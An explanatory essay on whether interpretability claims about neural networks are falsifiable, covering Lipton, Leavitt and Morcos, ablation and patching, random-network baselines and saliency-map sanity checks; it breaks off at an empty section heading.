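# The falsifiability critique of neural network interpretability, from visualizations to circuits

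## What interpretability researchers claim, and what it takes to test a claim

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes, or why it gives the output it does. Engineers write a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the network until its outputs are good. Nobody chooses those numbers one by one or writes down what they mean, so it takes research to find out how the finished network tells a bicycle from a dog. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that explains a network's behaviour by its internal parts and how they interact. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) require such work to examine the network's internals and to intervene on them to support claims about cause and effect.

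As of late 2026, the branch is large and unsettled. Its methods can extract millions of candidate features from a large language model, but Barez and colleagues find that many behaviours remain unexplained and that researchers have no accepted standard for comparing results. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team at the AI company Anthropic, which had long aimed at a full account of how networks work, now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 18 months.

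Critics have complained from the start that interpretability research rests on hand-picked examples, untested intuitions and stories that no observation could refute. The best-known early versions of this complaint are Zachary Lipton's, from 2016, and Leavitt and Morcos's, in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020). To judge it, readers need to know something about what researchers look at inside a network, what they conclude, and what would show the conclusion to be wrong.

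### The parts of a network

A network that sorts photographs by the object in them receives each photograph as a grid of numbers and transforms these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, also called neurons. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studies image networks in which a unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the unit's activation.

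Suppose a unit receives input from three earlier units, which respond to circles, thin lines radiating from a point, and fur. Its weights for them are 1.5, 2 and −1. On a photograph of a bicycle, the three earlier units have activations of 2, 1 and 0, so the unit's own activation is 1.5 × 2 + 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 5. On a photograph of a curled-up cat, their activations are 1, 0 and 3. The total is −1.5, which is negative, so the unit's activation is 0. Only the activations change from one photograph to the next, because the weights are fixed once training ends. Real units often have hundreds or thousands of inputs, all unlabeled.

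A researcher who sees this unit's activation rise for bicycles, cars and prams might call it a wheel detector. "Wheel" is then the feature, the property of the input that the unit is said to represent. Researchers may also assign a feature to a direction, a weighted combination of many units in a layer. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections said to carry out some task. In this example, a circuit for recognizing bicycles might include the circle and line units, the wheel unit, and the weights that lead from them to the answer "bicycle". The same terms apply to language models, which work on pieces of text instead of pixels.

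### What researchers look at

The simplest evidence is the dataset example. The researcher runs the network on a large collection of photographs, records the unit's activation on each, and looks at the ones that activate it most. An optimized image, or feature visualization, starts from random noise. A program works out which small change to each pixel would raise the unit's activation, makes the changes, and repeats this many times. Olah and colleagues value using the two together. Everything in the optimized image is there because it raised the activation, which establishes a causal link, while the dataset examples provide a check against real photographs and may reveal a second kind of thing that activates the unit.

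Heatmaps, or saliency maps, usually concern one output for one input. A common kind colours each pixel of a photograph by how strongly the score for "bicycle" would react to a small change in that pixel. If the wheels are highlighted, the viewer is likely to think that the network recognized the bicycle by its wheels.

Unlike these methods, ablation changes something inside the network. The researcher sets the unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and runs the network again. Barez and colleagues measure how necessary a component is by the share of performance lost to ablation. If accuracy on bicycles falls from 90% to 63%, the necessity score is 1 − 0.63/0.90 = 0.3.

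Activation patching replaces the activation with its value from another input. The researcher runs the network on images of a bicycle and a dog, then runs it on the dog again with the wheel unit's activation copied from the bicycle run. Suppose the score for "bicycle" is 0.9 on the bicycle, 0.1 on the dog and 0.3 on the dog after patching. The patch has recovered (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1), or a quarter, of the difference. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reported a similar experiment, in which Anthropic's researchers replaced the internal pattern for "spider" in their model Claude with the one for "ant", and its answer to a question about the number of legs changed from 8 to 6.

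### One unit, four claims

"This is a wheel detector" can mean at least four things:

1. The unit responds to wheels.
2. The unit responds only to wheels.
3. The network uses the unit to recognize things with wheels.
4. The network as a whole works this way, by putting objects together from parts that each have a unit of their own.

People switch between these kinds of claims without noticing, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions between information that is present in a network and information the network uses, between whether a part matters and what it does, and between what single parts do and how the whole is organized.

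A sceptic could refute the claim that the unit responds to wheels by collecting photographs of wheels without first looking at the activations, then showing that the unit activates no more strongly on them than on photographs without wheels. A more likely problem is that the unit responds to something that usually appears with wheels. If most wheels in the collection stand on asphalt, a unit for roads would have much the same top photographs, and only photographs of wheels without roads and of roads without wheels can separate the two readings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example with more at stake, in which every doctor in a translation model's training data is male, every man is a doctor, and a neuron causes masculine words in the output. Nobody can tell from such data whether the neuron stands for "doctor" or for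 "male", and only the first reading would mean that the model infers sex from profession.

One clear exception, such as a response to clock faces or sliced lemons, would refute the claim that the unit responds only to wheels. Finding one is harder, since it may rank well below the top photographs. A defender can also keep the "only" by redescribing what the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues described a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and considered it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In October 2026 one of them, Nick Cammarata, now at the company Goodfire, proposed that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he added that V-shaped flames and fox faces also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes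 have the opposite effect. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely. Redescribing a neuron this way is legitimate when the new description makes further predictions that someone can check, as it does here for flames and foxes, because a sufficiently vague description would fit any neuron.

Testing whether the network uses a unit requires a different kind of experiment, because a unit may track wheels perfectly while nothing later in the network depends on it. Similarly, Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers could read the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, though only some of those parts predicted how people categorized it. If ablating the wheel unit doesn't affect recognition of bicycles and cars, that is evidence against the claim that the network uses it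 to recognize them. If accuracy drops, the unit matters, but perhaps for some reason other than wheels. A more specific prediction is that accuracy will drop for vehicles but not for dogs. Even that result could mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once, whereas permanently removing the region disrupts the song only temporarily, because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream.

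Units chosen for being striking can't establish how the whole network works, however many there are. A random sample is a better start. Cammarata examined 500 randomly chosen neurons from the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL, an early language model, and judged that about 70% have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Sampling error could shift that figure by about 4 percentage points either way, and a stricter definition of "one main meaning" could shift it much further. A list of what single neurons mean also doesn't explain how they act together. Nanda gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects that, in combination with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. For the invented network, ablating every unit with a part-like label would directly refute the claim if the network still recognized objects as well as before.

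### When a prediction fails

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be incompatible with some possible observation. He admired Einstein's theory of relativity because it implied that massive bodies deflect light. Physicists at the time had good reason to think this improbable, and Arthur Eddington's 1919 observations might have contradicted it. Popper thought psychoanalysis, by contrast, could accommodate any human behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he also held the stricter view that observations support a theory only if they come from an attempt to refute it, with the criteria of refutation "laid down beforehand".

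The second demand matters a good deal in interpretability. "This is a wheel detector" is refutable in principle, but if nobody has said what would refute it, its defender can decide, when the unit also responds to clock faces, that a clock face is a sort of wheel. A claim is falsifiable in the useful sense only if its proponent names in advance some possible observation that would count against it. A claim that falls short can still be valuable. Popper allowed that untestable ideas can be enlightening, and a picture can give someone a good hypothesis, but the same picture cannot also serve as the test of that hypothesis.

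A failed prediction seldom shows by itself that a hypothesis is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out that a prediction follows only from a hypothesis together with auxiliary assumptions, such as those about instruments and conditions, and any of these may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives two classic examples. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's unexpected orbit the same way, by postulating a planet called Vulcan, but no such planet exists, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the orbit.

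Ablation experiments raise the same difficulty. If accuracy holds up after a researcher removes the wheel unit, a defender may say that other units took over. This reply is plausible, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when researchers remove a language model's attention heads, which carry information between positions in a text, later components partly compensate. The amount of compensation varies with the input. But the reply is also a claim about the network, and the defender should test it by looking for units whose activations change after the ablation, removing those too, and checking whether accuracy then falls.

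Researchers rarely state the assumptions under which their measurements would support their causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten mechanistic interpretability papers and found none with a section on these assumptions. A second audit, which covered 30 papers and used two human coders, had similar results, although some of the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

### Baselines, selection and the analyst's choices

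A null baseline is what a method reports when there is nothing to find. If the method still reports a finding, its findings elsewhere mean little. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis, which reported active spots in the salmon's brain. The analysis tested many spots separately and did not correct for the number of tests, so a few could appear active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar test of the language model BERT, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some measurements of its internal activity still correlated with whether the review was favourable.

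Correcting for the number of tests removes those correlations, but a subtler problem remains. A random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and a simple classifier trained on its activations predicted the reviews' sentiment better than chance. A method can therefore easily beat chance on a trained network and still do no better than it would on an untrained one. Researchers can check for this by running the method on both, for example on the trained network and 20 randomized ones. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would score higher than all 20 with a probability of 1 in 21, just under 5%.

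Cherry-picking in interpretability means showing examples that fit a claim without saying how the researcher chose them or how typical they are. The examples can be genuine, but readers may learn little from them about what is typical. Barez and colleagues still count cherry-picking among the field's problems in 2026, along with leaving out failures. Dataset examples are a borderline case. "The nine photographs with the highest activation" openly states an honest selection rule, but those nine may look nothing like the thousands that activate the unit moderately.

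The third hazard is that the same data can be analysed in many defensible ways, which can mislead even without selective display. Suppose a commuter wants to know whether a new route to work is faster. They must decide whether to count the day of the roadworks, whether to include parking time, whether to compare averages or typical days, and whether to leave out Fridays. Either answer to each question is defensible, and four two-way choices make 16 possible analyses. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of favouring the new route by luck, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Analyses of the same journeys overlap, so the true figure is lower, but a commuter who likes the new route still has many ways to find in its favour without being dishonest. Psychologists call such choices researcher degrees of freedom. In an ablation study, they include the value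 that replaces the activation, the inputs, and the measure of performance. Hu and colleagues note that activation patching results can change with the metric and with how the researcher corrupts the input.

Five questions therefore apply to any published result. Did the researchers claim that part of the network responds to something, that it responds only to that thing, that the network uses the response, or that the whole network works in a certain way? What evidence did they give? What would have refuted the claim, and did they say so before looking at the results? Did anyone run the test? What did it show? Critics have used "unfalsifiable" for two different faults: making a claim that no observation could refute, and leaving a claim untested when a quick test could have refuted it.

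## The criticism as first stated: Lipton in 2016, Leavitt and Morcos in 2020

Lipton objects that researchers call models interpretable without saying what they mean by it, so it is unclear what would show them to be wrong. Leavitt and Morcos's complaint is that researchers form an intuition from a few vivid examples and don't go on to test it. People often cite the two papers together for the single charge that interpretability research is unfalsifiable, but a field could fix either problem and still have the other.

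### Lipton on a word with no agreed meaning

In the mid-2010s, machine learning papers often claimed that one kind of model was more interpretable than another. A common claim was that linear models, which add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) pointed out that few papers defined the term. After reading the literature, Lipton concluded that the term was ill-defined, rather than having an agreed definition that nobody had written down, and that claims about it therefore "may exhibit a quasi-scientific character".

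Lipton's main evidence is that researchers wanted interpretability for different reasons. Some wanted people to trust a model, some hoped to discover causes in the data, and others wanted to check that decisions were fair. In all these cases, he thought, people ask for an interpretation because accuracy on test data doesn't measure something they care about. For instance, one model predicted that pneumonia patients were less likely to die if they also had asthma. This was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken that treatment away. An explanation that helps a doctor notice this problem might not reassure a patient, so explanations for these two purposes would need different tests.

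Lipton sorted the proposed meanings into two groups. The first, transparency, concerns how a model works. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could step through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. In looser senses, it is transparent if each input and weight has an intuitive meaning, or if researchers understand the training procedure well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. Linear models are not always more transparent than neural networks. A linear model with thousands of inputs is harder to step through than a small neural network, and its weights can mislead. For example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes factors such as old age.

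Post-hoc explanations give useful information about a trained model without necessarily showing how it works. They include saliency maps, visualizations, verbal explanations, and examples the model treats as similar. Lipton valued them because they let people use an accurate but opaque model. He also saw them as the only way in which humans are interpretable, since people explain their decisions without describing what their neurons did.

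But he warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. In one system he discussed, one model learned to play a game and a second learned to explain the first model's strategy in words. Researchers trained the second model to produce the explanations that human players had given, so it could do this well without correctly describing the first model's decisions. People do something similar when they attribute university admissions decisions to "leadership" or "originality" and so disguise discrimination.

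Lipton proposed that anyone who makes a claim about interpretability should define the term. If they claim that a model is transparent, they can show this directly. If they offer a post-hoc explanation, they should state an objective and give evidence that the explanation achieves it.

Lipton asked for "falsifiable propositions" in only one place, a discussion of European rules that would entitle people to have automated decisions explained and to contest them. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it refused a loan because their debts exceed 40% of their income. The applicant can dispute this by producing payslips. If the bank says instead that the applicant does not resemble a reliable borrower, the applicant has little to dispute. Lipton's demand therefore concerned explanations for people affected by a decision, not researchers' hypotheses about the inside of a network, although the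 same reasoning would apply to those hypotheses.

The passage is missing from the 2018 magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which is blunter in other respects. Lipton now wrote that claims about interpretability "exhibit" a quasi-scientific character, not that they "may" do so, and he added that work on visualization lacks "a rigorous standard of correctness". He also discussed a method that explains an image classifier's output by dividing the image into patches and estimating how much each one matters. The result may depend strongly on how the researcher chooses the patches, and without a defined objective nobody can say which choice is right. This is close to a complaint about researcher degrees of freedom, though neither version accuses anyone of cherry-picking. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explainable AI (XAI), reads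 Lipton as saying that the field lacks a proper formulation of its problem.

His argument does not apply to every claim in the field. "This unit responds to wheels" and "people who see this list of rules can predict the model's output" are both testable, whatever "interpretable" means. The argument works best against papers that call a model or method interpretable without saying anything more specific. Lipton thought there were many such papers but didn't count them. A recent count suggests that definitions are still rare. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, used a language model to answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve. Lipton would presumably have accepted a clear definition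 in words, so the share that meets his standard may be higher.

### From definitions to tests

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, observed that most evaluations of interpretability relied on some notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They thought this standard had some value, because an explanation that makes sense to people has passed a first test. But it cannot be used to compare two methods that both make sense, or to tell whether a method that helps doctors will also help engineers.

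Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways to evaluate an explanation. The most demanding is to test whether it helps the intended users with their real work, for example whether doctors make better diagnoses. A simpler experiment gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output from an input and an explanation. The third involves no people and measures a stand-in for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a list. They considered such stand-ins most appropriate once experiments had shown that people could understand that type of model. They also argued that the evaluation should match the claim, so researchers who claim their method helps doctors should test whether it does.

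In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticized machine learning as a whole. One of their four complaints was that researchers present speculation as explanation. Their example was batch normalization, a widely used technique for training networks. The paper that introduced it attributed its success to a reduction in "internal covariate shift", without defining the term precisely enough for anyone to check whether this was true, and later papers repeated the explanation as a known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt did not object to speculation itself, and they praised the paper on dropout, another training technique, for putting its comparison to sexual reproduction in a section clearly labelled "Motivation". They also took examples of bad practice from their own work.

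### Leavitt and Morcos on untested intuitions

Leavitt and Morcos, then both at Facebook AI Research, focused more on how researchers work than on what "interpretability" means. By 2020, several studies had found serious flaws in popular methods, and other researchers had begun to repair them. Leavitt and Morcos asked which habits had allowed these flaws. They argued that researchers rely too much on intuition, particularly when they carry it over from simple systems to networks with thousands of units.

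They illustrate the danger with the normal distribution, or bell curve. In one dimension, values cluster around the centre, and about 68% of them lie within one standard deviation of it. In many dimensions, hardly any points lie near the centre, even though the density is highest there, so it is wrong to imagine a cloud with most of its points in the middle. Suppose each point has 10,000 coordinates, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square of each coordinate is 1 on average, so the squares add up to about 10,000, and the point's distance from the centre is about √10,000, or 100. The random differences between coordinates largely cancel out, so more than 99% of points lie between 98 and 102 from the centre, in a thin shell like a soap bubble.

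An analogy like this can show that intuition may fail in high dimensions, but not that any particular intuition about networks has failed. It does apply fairly directly to pictures of what a unit detects. Leavitt and Morcos borrow an example from the researcher Ferenc Huszár, in which a neuron responds to random noise that looks like television static. A program that searches for the neuron's ideal input might produce a plain grey square, which corresponds to the centre of the distribution but looks nothing like the static.

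Leavitt and Morcos argue that researchers too often make two assumptions without checking them. The first is that the method reflects the model. A heatmap that highlights a cat's ears might show what the network relied on, or the method might highlight outlines in any photograph, whatever the network had learned. The second is that the example reflects the phenomenon. The photographs that activate a unit most strongly may not be typical of what activates it. These assumptions can fail separately and need different checks. A researcher can check the method by changing the network and seeing whether the explanation changes too, and check the examples by reporting where they fall in the full range of the unit's activations.

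Leavitt and Morcos argue that the main obstacle to better research is a shortage of specific, falsifiable hypotheses, with a clear statement of what an experiment would show if the hypothesis were false. They add that researchers often don't verify that what a method measures matters to the network.

Visualization makes both problems worse, because a vivid picture gives people a feeling of understanding whether or not it is accurate. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers to be more sceptical the more intuitive a result feels, or to "question their 'wow'". Lack of measurement is also a problem, because nobody can inspect enough pictures by eye to cover all the models, inputs and settings that matter. Researchers look at a few instead, and Leavitt and Morcos warn that this can lead to cherry-picking, which may be unintentional. They compare a visualization to a Rorschach test, in which people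 describe what they see in inkblots, since a researcher may see what they already believed.

The last impediment is a lack of controlled experiments with people. If a heatmap is meant to help people understand a network, researchers should test whether people who see it predict the network's behaviour better than people who don't.

Most of this advice is hard to dispute, and Leavitt and Morcos do not present it as new. The recommendation to quantify is the most debatable. They write that a hypothesis nobody can quantify "risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis", but a single clear exception can refute some claims, such as the claim that a unit responds only to wheels. Numbers matter more when the claim is about what a unit usually does, or how much the network depends on that unit.

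Leavitt and Morcos still prefer an intuitive method to an unintuitive one, other things being equal, and they accept that a method may only suggest a hypothesis for researchers to test in some other way. As an example of good practice, they cite a study of image-generating networks in which researchers identified groups of units and then manipulated them to control whether windows or people appeared in the pictures. Showing only that the units' activity correlated with windows would have been weaker evidence.

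### How common the faults are

Leavitt and Morcos's evidence comes from two case studies, one of saliency maps and one of research on single neurons, which they chose because later tests had undermined earlier conclusions. The cases establish that untested intuitions have misled researchers, but two cases chosen for this reason can't establish how often that happens, which the claim "too frequently" requires. Their own rule is that anyone who presents examples should show how these compare with the rest.

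*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced a method for explaining models, published at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning individual examples that looked convincing. Another 58% included some quantitative evaluation, and 22% included a study with users. The complaint therefore applied to a large minority of papers, and that share was already falling when Leavitt and Morcos wrote.

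The 58% may give too favourable a picture, though. Many of these papers measured only one property of the explanation, often coherence, which is how well the explanation agrees with what people already know or expect. For example, a researcher might measure how often heatmaps overlap with the object in the photograph, but a method that ignored the network and simply outlined objects would also score well. Leavitt and Morcos wanted measurement to prevent this confusion. Of the more recent papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues examined, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, or how closely the explanation matches what the network does. The language model recorded only these claims and did not judge whether the tests were any good.

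Estimates of how many explainable AI papers include experiments with people vary widely. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest share. Its keyword search found 18,254 papers, of which 253 also had terms such as "user interview" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. But the search would have missed papers that described a user study only in the main text, so the true share is probably much higher. Nauta and colleagues' figure of 22% is more credible for the conferences they covered, because it comes from classifying the papers themselves. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their papers. These last two reviews covered different conferences and used different methods, so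 the lower figure does not establish a decline, but in both, most papers had no user study.

### The ladder of hypotheses

Leavitt and Morcos show what they want instead by improving one hypothesis in four steps, from "very weak" to "strong". The hypothesis concerns feature-selective neurons, which respond strongly to inputs with a certain feature, such as curves, and weakly to others.

The very weak version is that these neurons are "the foundation" of how networks function. No experiment could refute this, because nobody has said what it would mean for them not to be the foundation.

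The weak version predicts that if feature selectivity is important, researchers should find feature-selective neurons. This prediction could fail, since they might find none. But finding some shows very little, because a few neurons in a large network may look selective by chance, and a selective neuron may have no effect on the output. Finding none would not be conclusive either, because the researchers may have looked in the wrong way, as Morcos points out in slides for a 2021 tutorial.

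The average version makes a causal claim. If feature selectivity is necessary for the highest accuracy, then ablating feature-selective neurons should reduce accuracy. "Necessary" is more precise than "important", and it leads directly to an experiment. But the prediction lacks a comparison. If ablating any neuron reduces accuracy, then a drop after ablating the selective ones doesn't show that selectivity matters.

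The strong version predicts that ablating curve neurons will reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, in proportion to how selective each neuron is. Suppose three neurons have selectivity scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. If ablating them one at a time reduces accuracy on round objects by 1, 2 and 4 percentage points, the prediction is correct. If each ablation reduces accuracy by 3 points, the prediction is wrong, even though all three neurons affect accuracy.

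The strong version also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network represents curves mainly by a direction across many units. If so, removing the activity along this direction should do more damage than ablating the single neurons. An experimenter can therefore learn something from either result, whereas a test of the average version only shows whether one hypothesis survives.

Leavitt and Morcos also count it as an advantage of the strong version that its two experiments separate necessity from sufficiency, but neither experiment tests sufficiency. One removes single neurons and the other removes directions, and a drop in accuracy shows how much the network depends on what was removed, not whether that would be enough by itself. Suppose a network recognizes wheels with the help of two curve neurons, A and B. If either neuron is enough by itself, ablating A changes nothing, even though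 A is sufficient. If the network needs both, ablating A stops it from recognizing wheels, even though A is not sufficient. To find out whether A is sufficient, the researcher has to keep A and remove B.

If accuracy survives the removal of the curve neurons, the entire rest of the network is sufficient for that accuracy, but this doesn't show that the direction representing curves is sufficient by itself. That direction may also depend heavily on the same curve neurons, in which case the two ablations overlap.

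The claim is odd because Leavitt and Morcos explain the limits of ablation earlier in the same paper. They say that ablating single neurons can't establish sufficiency, by which they mean whether selective neurons help a network perform well. It also can't show that networks need to learn selective neurons at all, since it removes a neuron from a network that learned to work with it. To answer those questions, they had developed an experiment that discourages selectivity during training. In his slides from the following year, Morcos no longer lists the separation of necessity from sufficiency among the strong version's merits, and the only fault he lists is that the hypothesis is "verbose".

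Activation patching can distinguish necessary components from sufficient ones if researchers use it in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a small circuit that responds to the words "Nobel Peace", in which an attention head feeds into a neuron. The circuit stopped working when they corrupted the head's output, the neuron's output or the representations of the words, so all three were necessary. They then started from a corrupted input and restored one component at a time. Restoring the neuron's output was enough to bring back the behaviour, but restoring either of the others was not.

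Researchers still confuse the two ideas, sometimes the other way round. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a common pattern in which researchers patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and claim that these components are the mechanism behind it. The experiment shows that changing these components is one way to change the behaviour. Changing other components might work equally well, and the network might not need the patched ones.

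### Where causal research stands on the ladder

Lee and colleagues apply Leavitt and Morcos's standard to more recent work. They judge that causal and mechanistic research meets it better than heatmaps and visualizations do, because such research more often offers weakly to moderately falsifiable hypotheses, roughly comparable to the weak and average versions of the hypothesis about selective neurons. They give this judgment in one sentence and don't score individual papers, so it is best treated as an informed impression. It is plausible, since researchers who ablate a component usually expect a particular change. To reach the strong version, they would also need to predict the size of the effect and test a rival explanation.

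Lee and colleagues also rate whether four families of methods are falsifiable. They answer yes for concept bottleneck models, which researchers train to identify concepts chosen by experts and to base their output on them. They answer no for attention patterns, which show how strongly a model connects different parts of a text. They answer "maybe" for probing, which trains a simple classifier to read information from a network's activations, and for sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large set. A rating for a whole method can only be approximate, because falsifiability is a property of individual claims. The same sparse autoencoder could produce a claim that is hard to refute, such as "this feature is about honesty", and one that is easy to refute, such as "suppressing this feature will make the model give more false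 answers to these 200 questions".

Lee and colleagues' verdict is fairly favourable, but they also say that causal interpretations "often fail to be falsifiable". They give two main reasons, and only the second supports the charge. The first is that interventions have inconsistent effects. For example, researchers used chat-formatted text to find a feature associated with refusing requests, and the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. A claim that this feature represents refusal wherever it occurs would be falsifiable, because this result refutes it.

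The other reason is that several features can appear to influence the same behaviour, with no principled way to decide which is the real cause. This is a better argument, because a researcher whose preferred feature fails a test can switch to another that fits the same data. Researchers can avoid this by naming the feature in advance and finding inputs on which the candidates predict different outputs.

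## Saliency maps: pictures that hardly changed when the network was randomized

The first of Leavitt and Morcos's two case studies is about saliency maps. By 2020 researchers had applied these maps to medical scans, where a misleading picture could do harm. The best-known evidence against them is a 2018 study that tested whether the maps change when the network is randomized.

### How to compute a gradient map

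Most saliency maps start from the gradient. Let x be a photograph, as a list of pixel values, and S(x) the network's score for one answer, such as "bicycle". The map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

Each pixel's entry is the rate at which the score changes when only that pixel changes.

Suppose a photograph has three pixels, with values 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9, and the network computes

S(x) = 3 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 × x₃.

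The score is 3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.25. Raising the first pixel by 0.01 raises the score by 0.03, raising the second lowers it by 0.03, and raising the third adds only 0.005. The gradient is therefore (3, −3, 0.5). Many maps leave out the signs, so a viewer sees two bright pixels and a dim one.

Plain gradient maps often look noisy, and researchers have proposed many variants:

- Gradient × input multiplies each entry by the pixel's value, which gives (2.4, −0.6, 0.45) in the example.
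- Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images that fade in from a baseline, usually a black image, and multiplies the result by the difference between the photograph and the baseline.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for several noisy copies of the photograph.
- Guided backpropagation works backwards through the layers, as the ordinary gradient calculation does, but sets negative values to zero on the way. The resulting pictures are crisp.
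- Grad-CAM uses a late layer whose units still correspond to regions of the photograph, and produces a coarse patch of colour. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies this patch by the guided backpropagation map.

A gradient map is weak evidence of whether the network recognized a bicycle by its wheels. If the bicycle score is already near its maximum, making the wheels slightly clearer may not change it, so the wheels can appear dark on the map even though the network relied on them.

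For a map to be evidence at all, it must depend on what the network has learned.

### Two tests with randomized networks

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this requirement in two ways. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers. If the weights 3 and 0.5 in the example become −1 and 2, the gradient becomes (−1, 1, 2), and the third pixel is now the brightest. The plain gradient passes the test in this case.

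Their largest experiment used Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs from the ImageNet collection. They randomized it in 17 steps, from the layers nearest the output down to those nearest the input, and computed new maps at each step. They also tried randomizing a single layer while leaving the others as trained. They repeated the experiment on small networks that classify handwritten digits or pictures of clothing.

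They compared the maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, which show whether two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order, one using signed values and the other absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges in the maps. To get a baseline for the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise. Each measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

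Randomizing the weights changed the gradient and Grad-CAM maps but not the guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM maps, no matter how much of the network was random. In one example, Adebayo and colleagues applied guided backpropagation to an X-ray from a competition on estimating children's bone age. The maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable.

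Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The rank correlation between the original maps and those from the randomized network fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized, when the values kept their signs. When only absolute values were compared, the maps remained similar, and a viewer could still see the bird from the photograph in them after several blocks of the network had been randomized.

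For the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7, and trained networks to more than 95% accuracy on these data. Such a network can only memorize, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method produces the same maps for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, the maps can't explain how images relate to their correct labels. Gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. In integrated gradients and gradient × input maps, many values changed sign, but the digit stayed clearly visible.

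Two methods passed, two failed, and the results for the others depended on the measure. Leavitt and Morcos report that "many" of the methods produced nearly identical maps, while *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) stresses that only two fully passed. Both descriptions are defensible, but neither justifies dismissing saliency maps as a class. Adebayo and colleagues hoped for stricter evaluation of new methods and did not want their paper read as a verdict on existing ones.

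### Why an outline looks like an explanation

As a further control, Adebayo and colleagues ran an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness. It uses no network or training, but its pictures looked very much like some of the saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation.

They traced part of the resemblance to the way image networks slide small filters across the image and set negative results to zero. Take a row of pixels with the values 9, 9, 9, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1, and a filter that adds −2 times the pixel on the left, the pixel itself, and 2 times the pixel on the right. In the flat stretches the results are 9 or 1, both positive. At the two pixels next to the drop, they are −7 and −15, which become zero. If the network's score is the sum of all the results, its gradients for the second to the seventh pixel are 1, 3, 2, −2, −1 and 1. Away from the edge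 the gradient is always 1, so the pixels near the edge stand out even though the filter was never trained.

Multiplying the gradient by the input has a similar effect. A black pixel has the value zero, so its entry in the map is zero whatever the network has learned. A white digit on a black background will therefore appear in the map even if the gradient is random.

These outlines look right to people. Leavitt and Morcos point out that edges attract human attention, so a map that emphasizes them will agree with what people already find important. ImageNet photographs also tend to show one object in the middle, and a sketch of that object looks like a picture of what the network recognized. A viewer who sees the correct object highlighted has no reason to suspect that a random network would have produced the same picture.

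### Disputes over the randomization test

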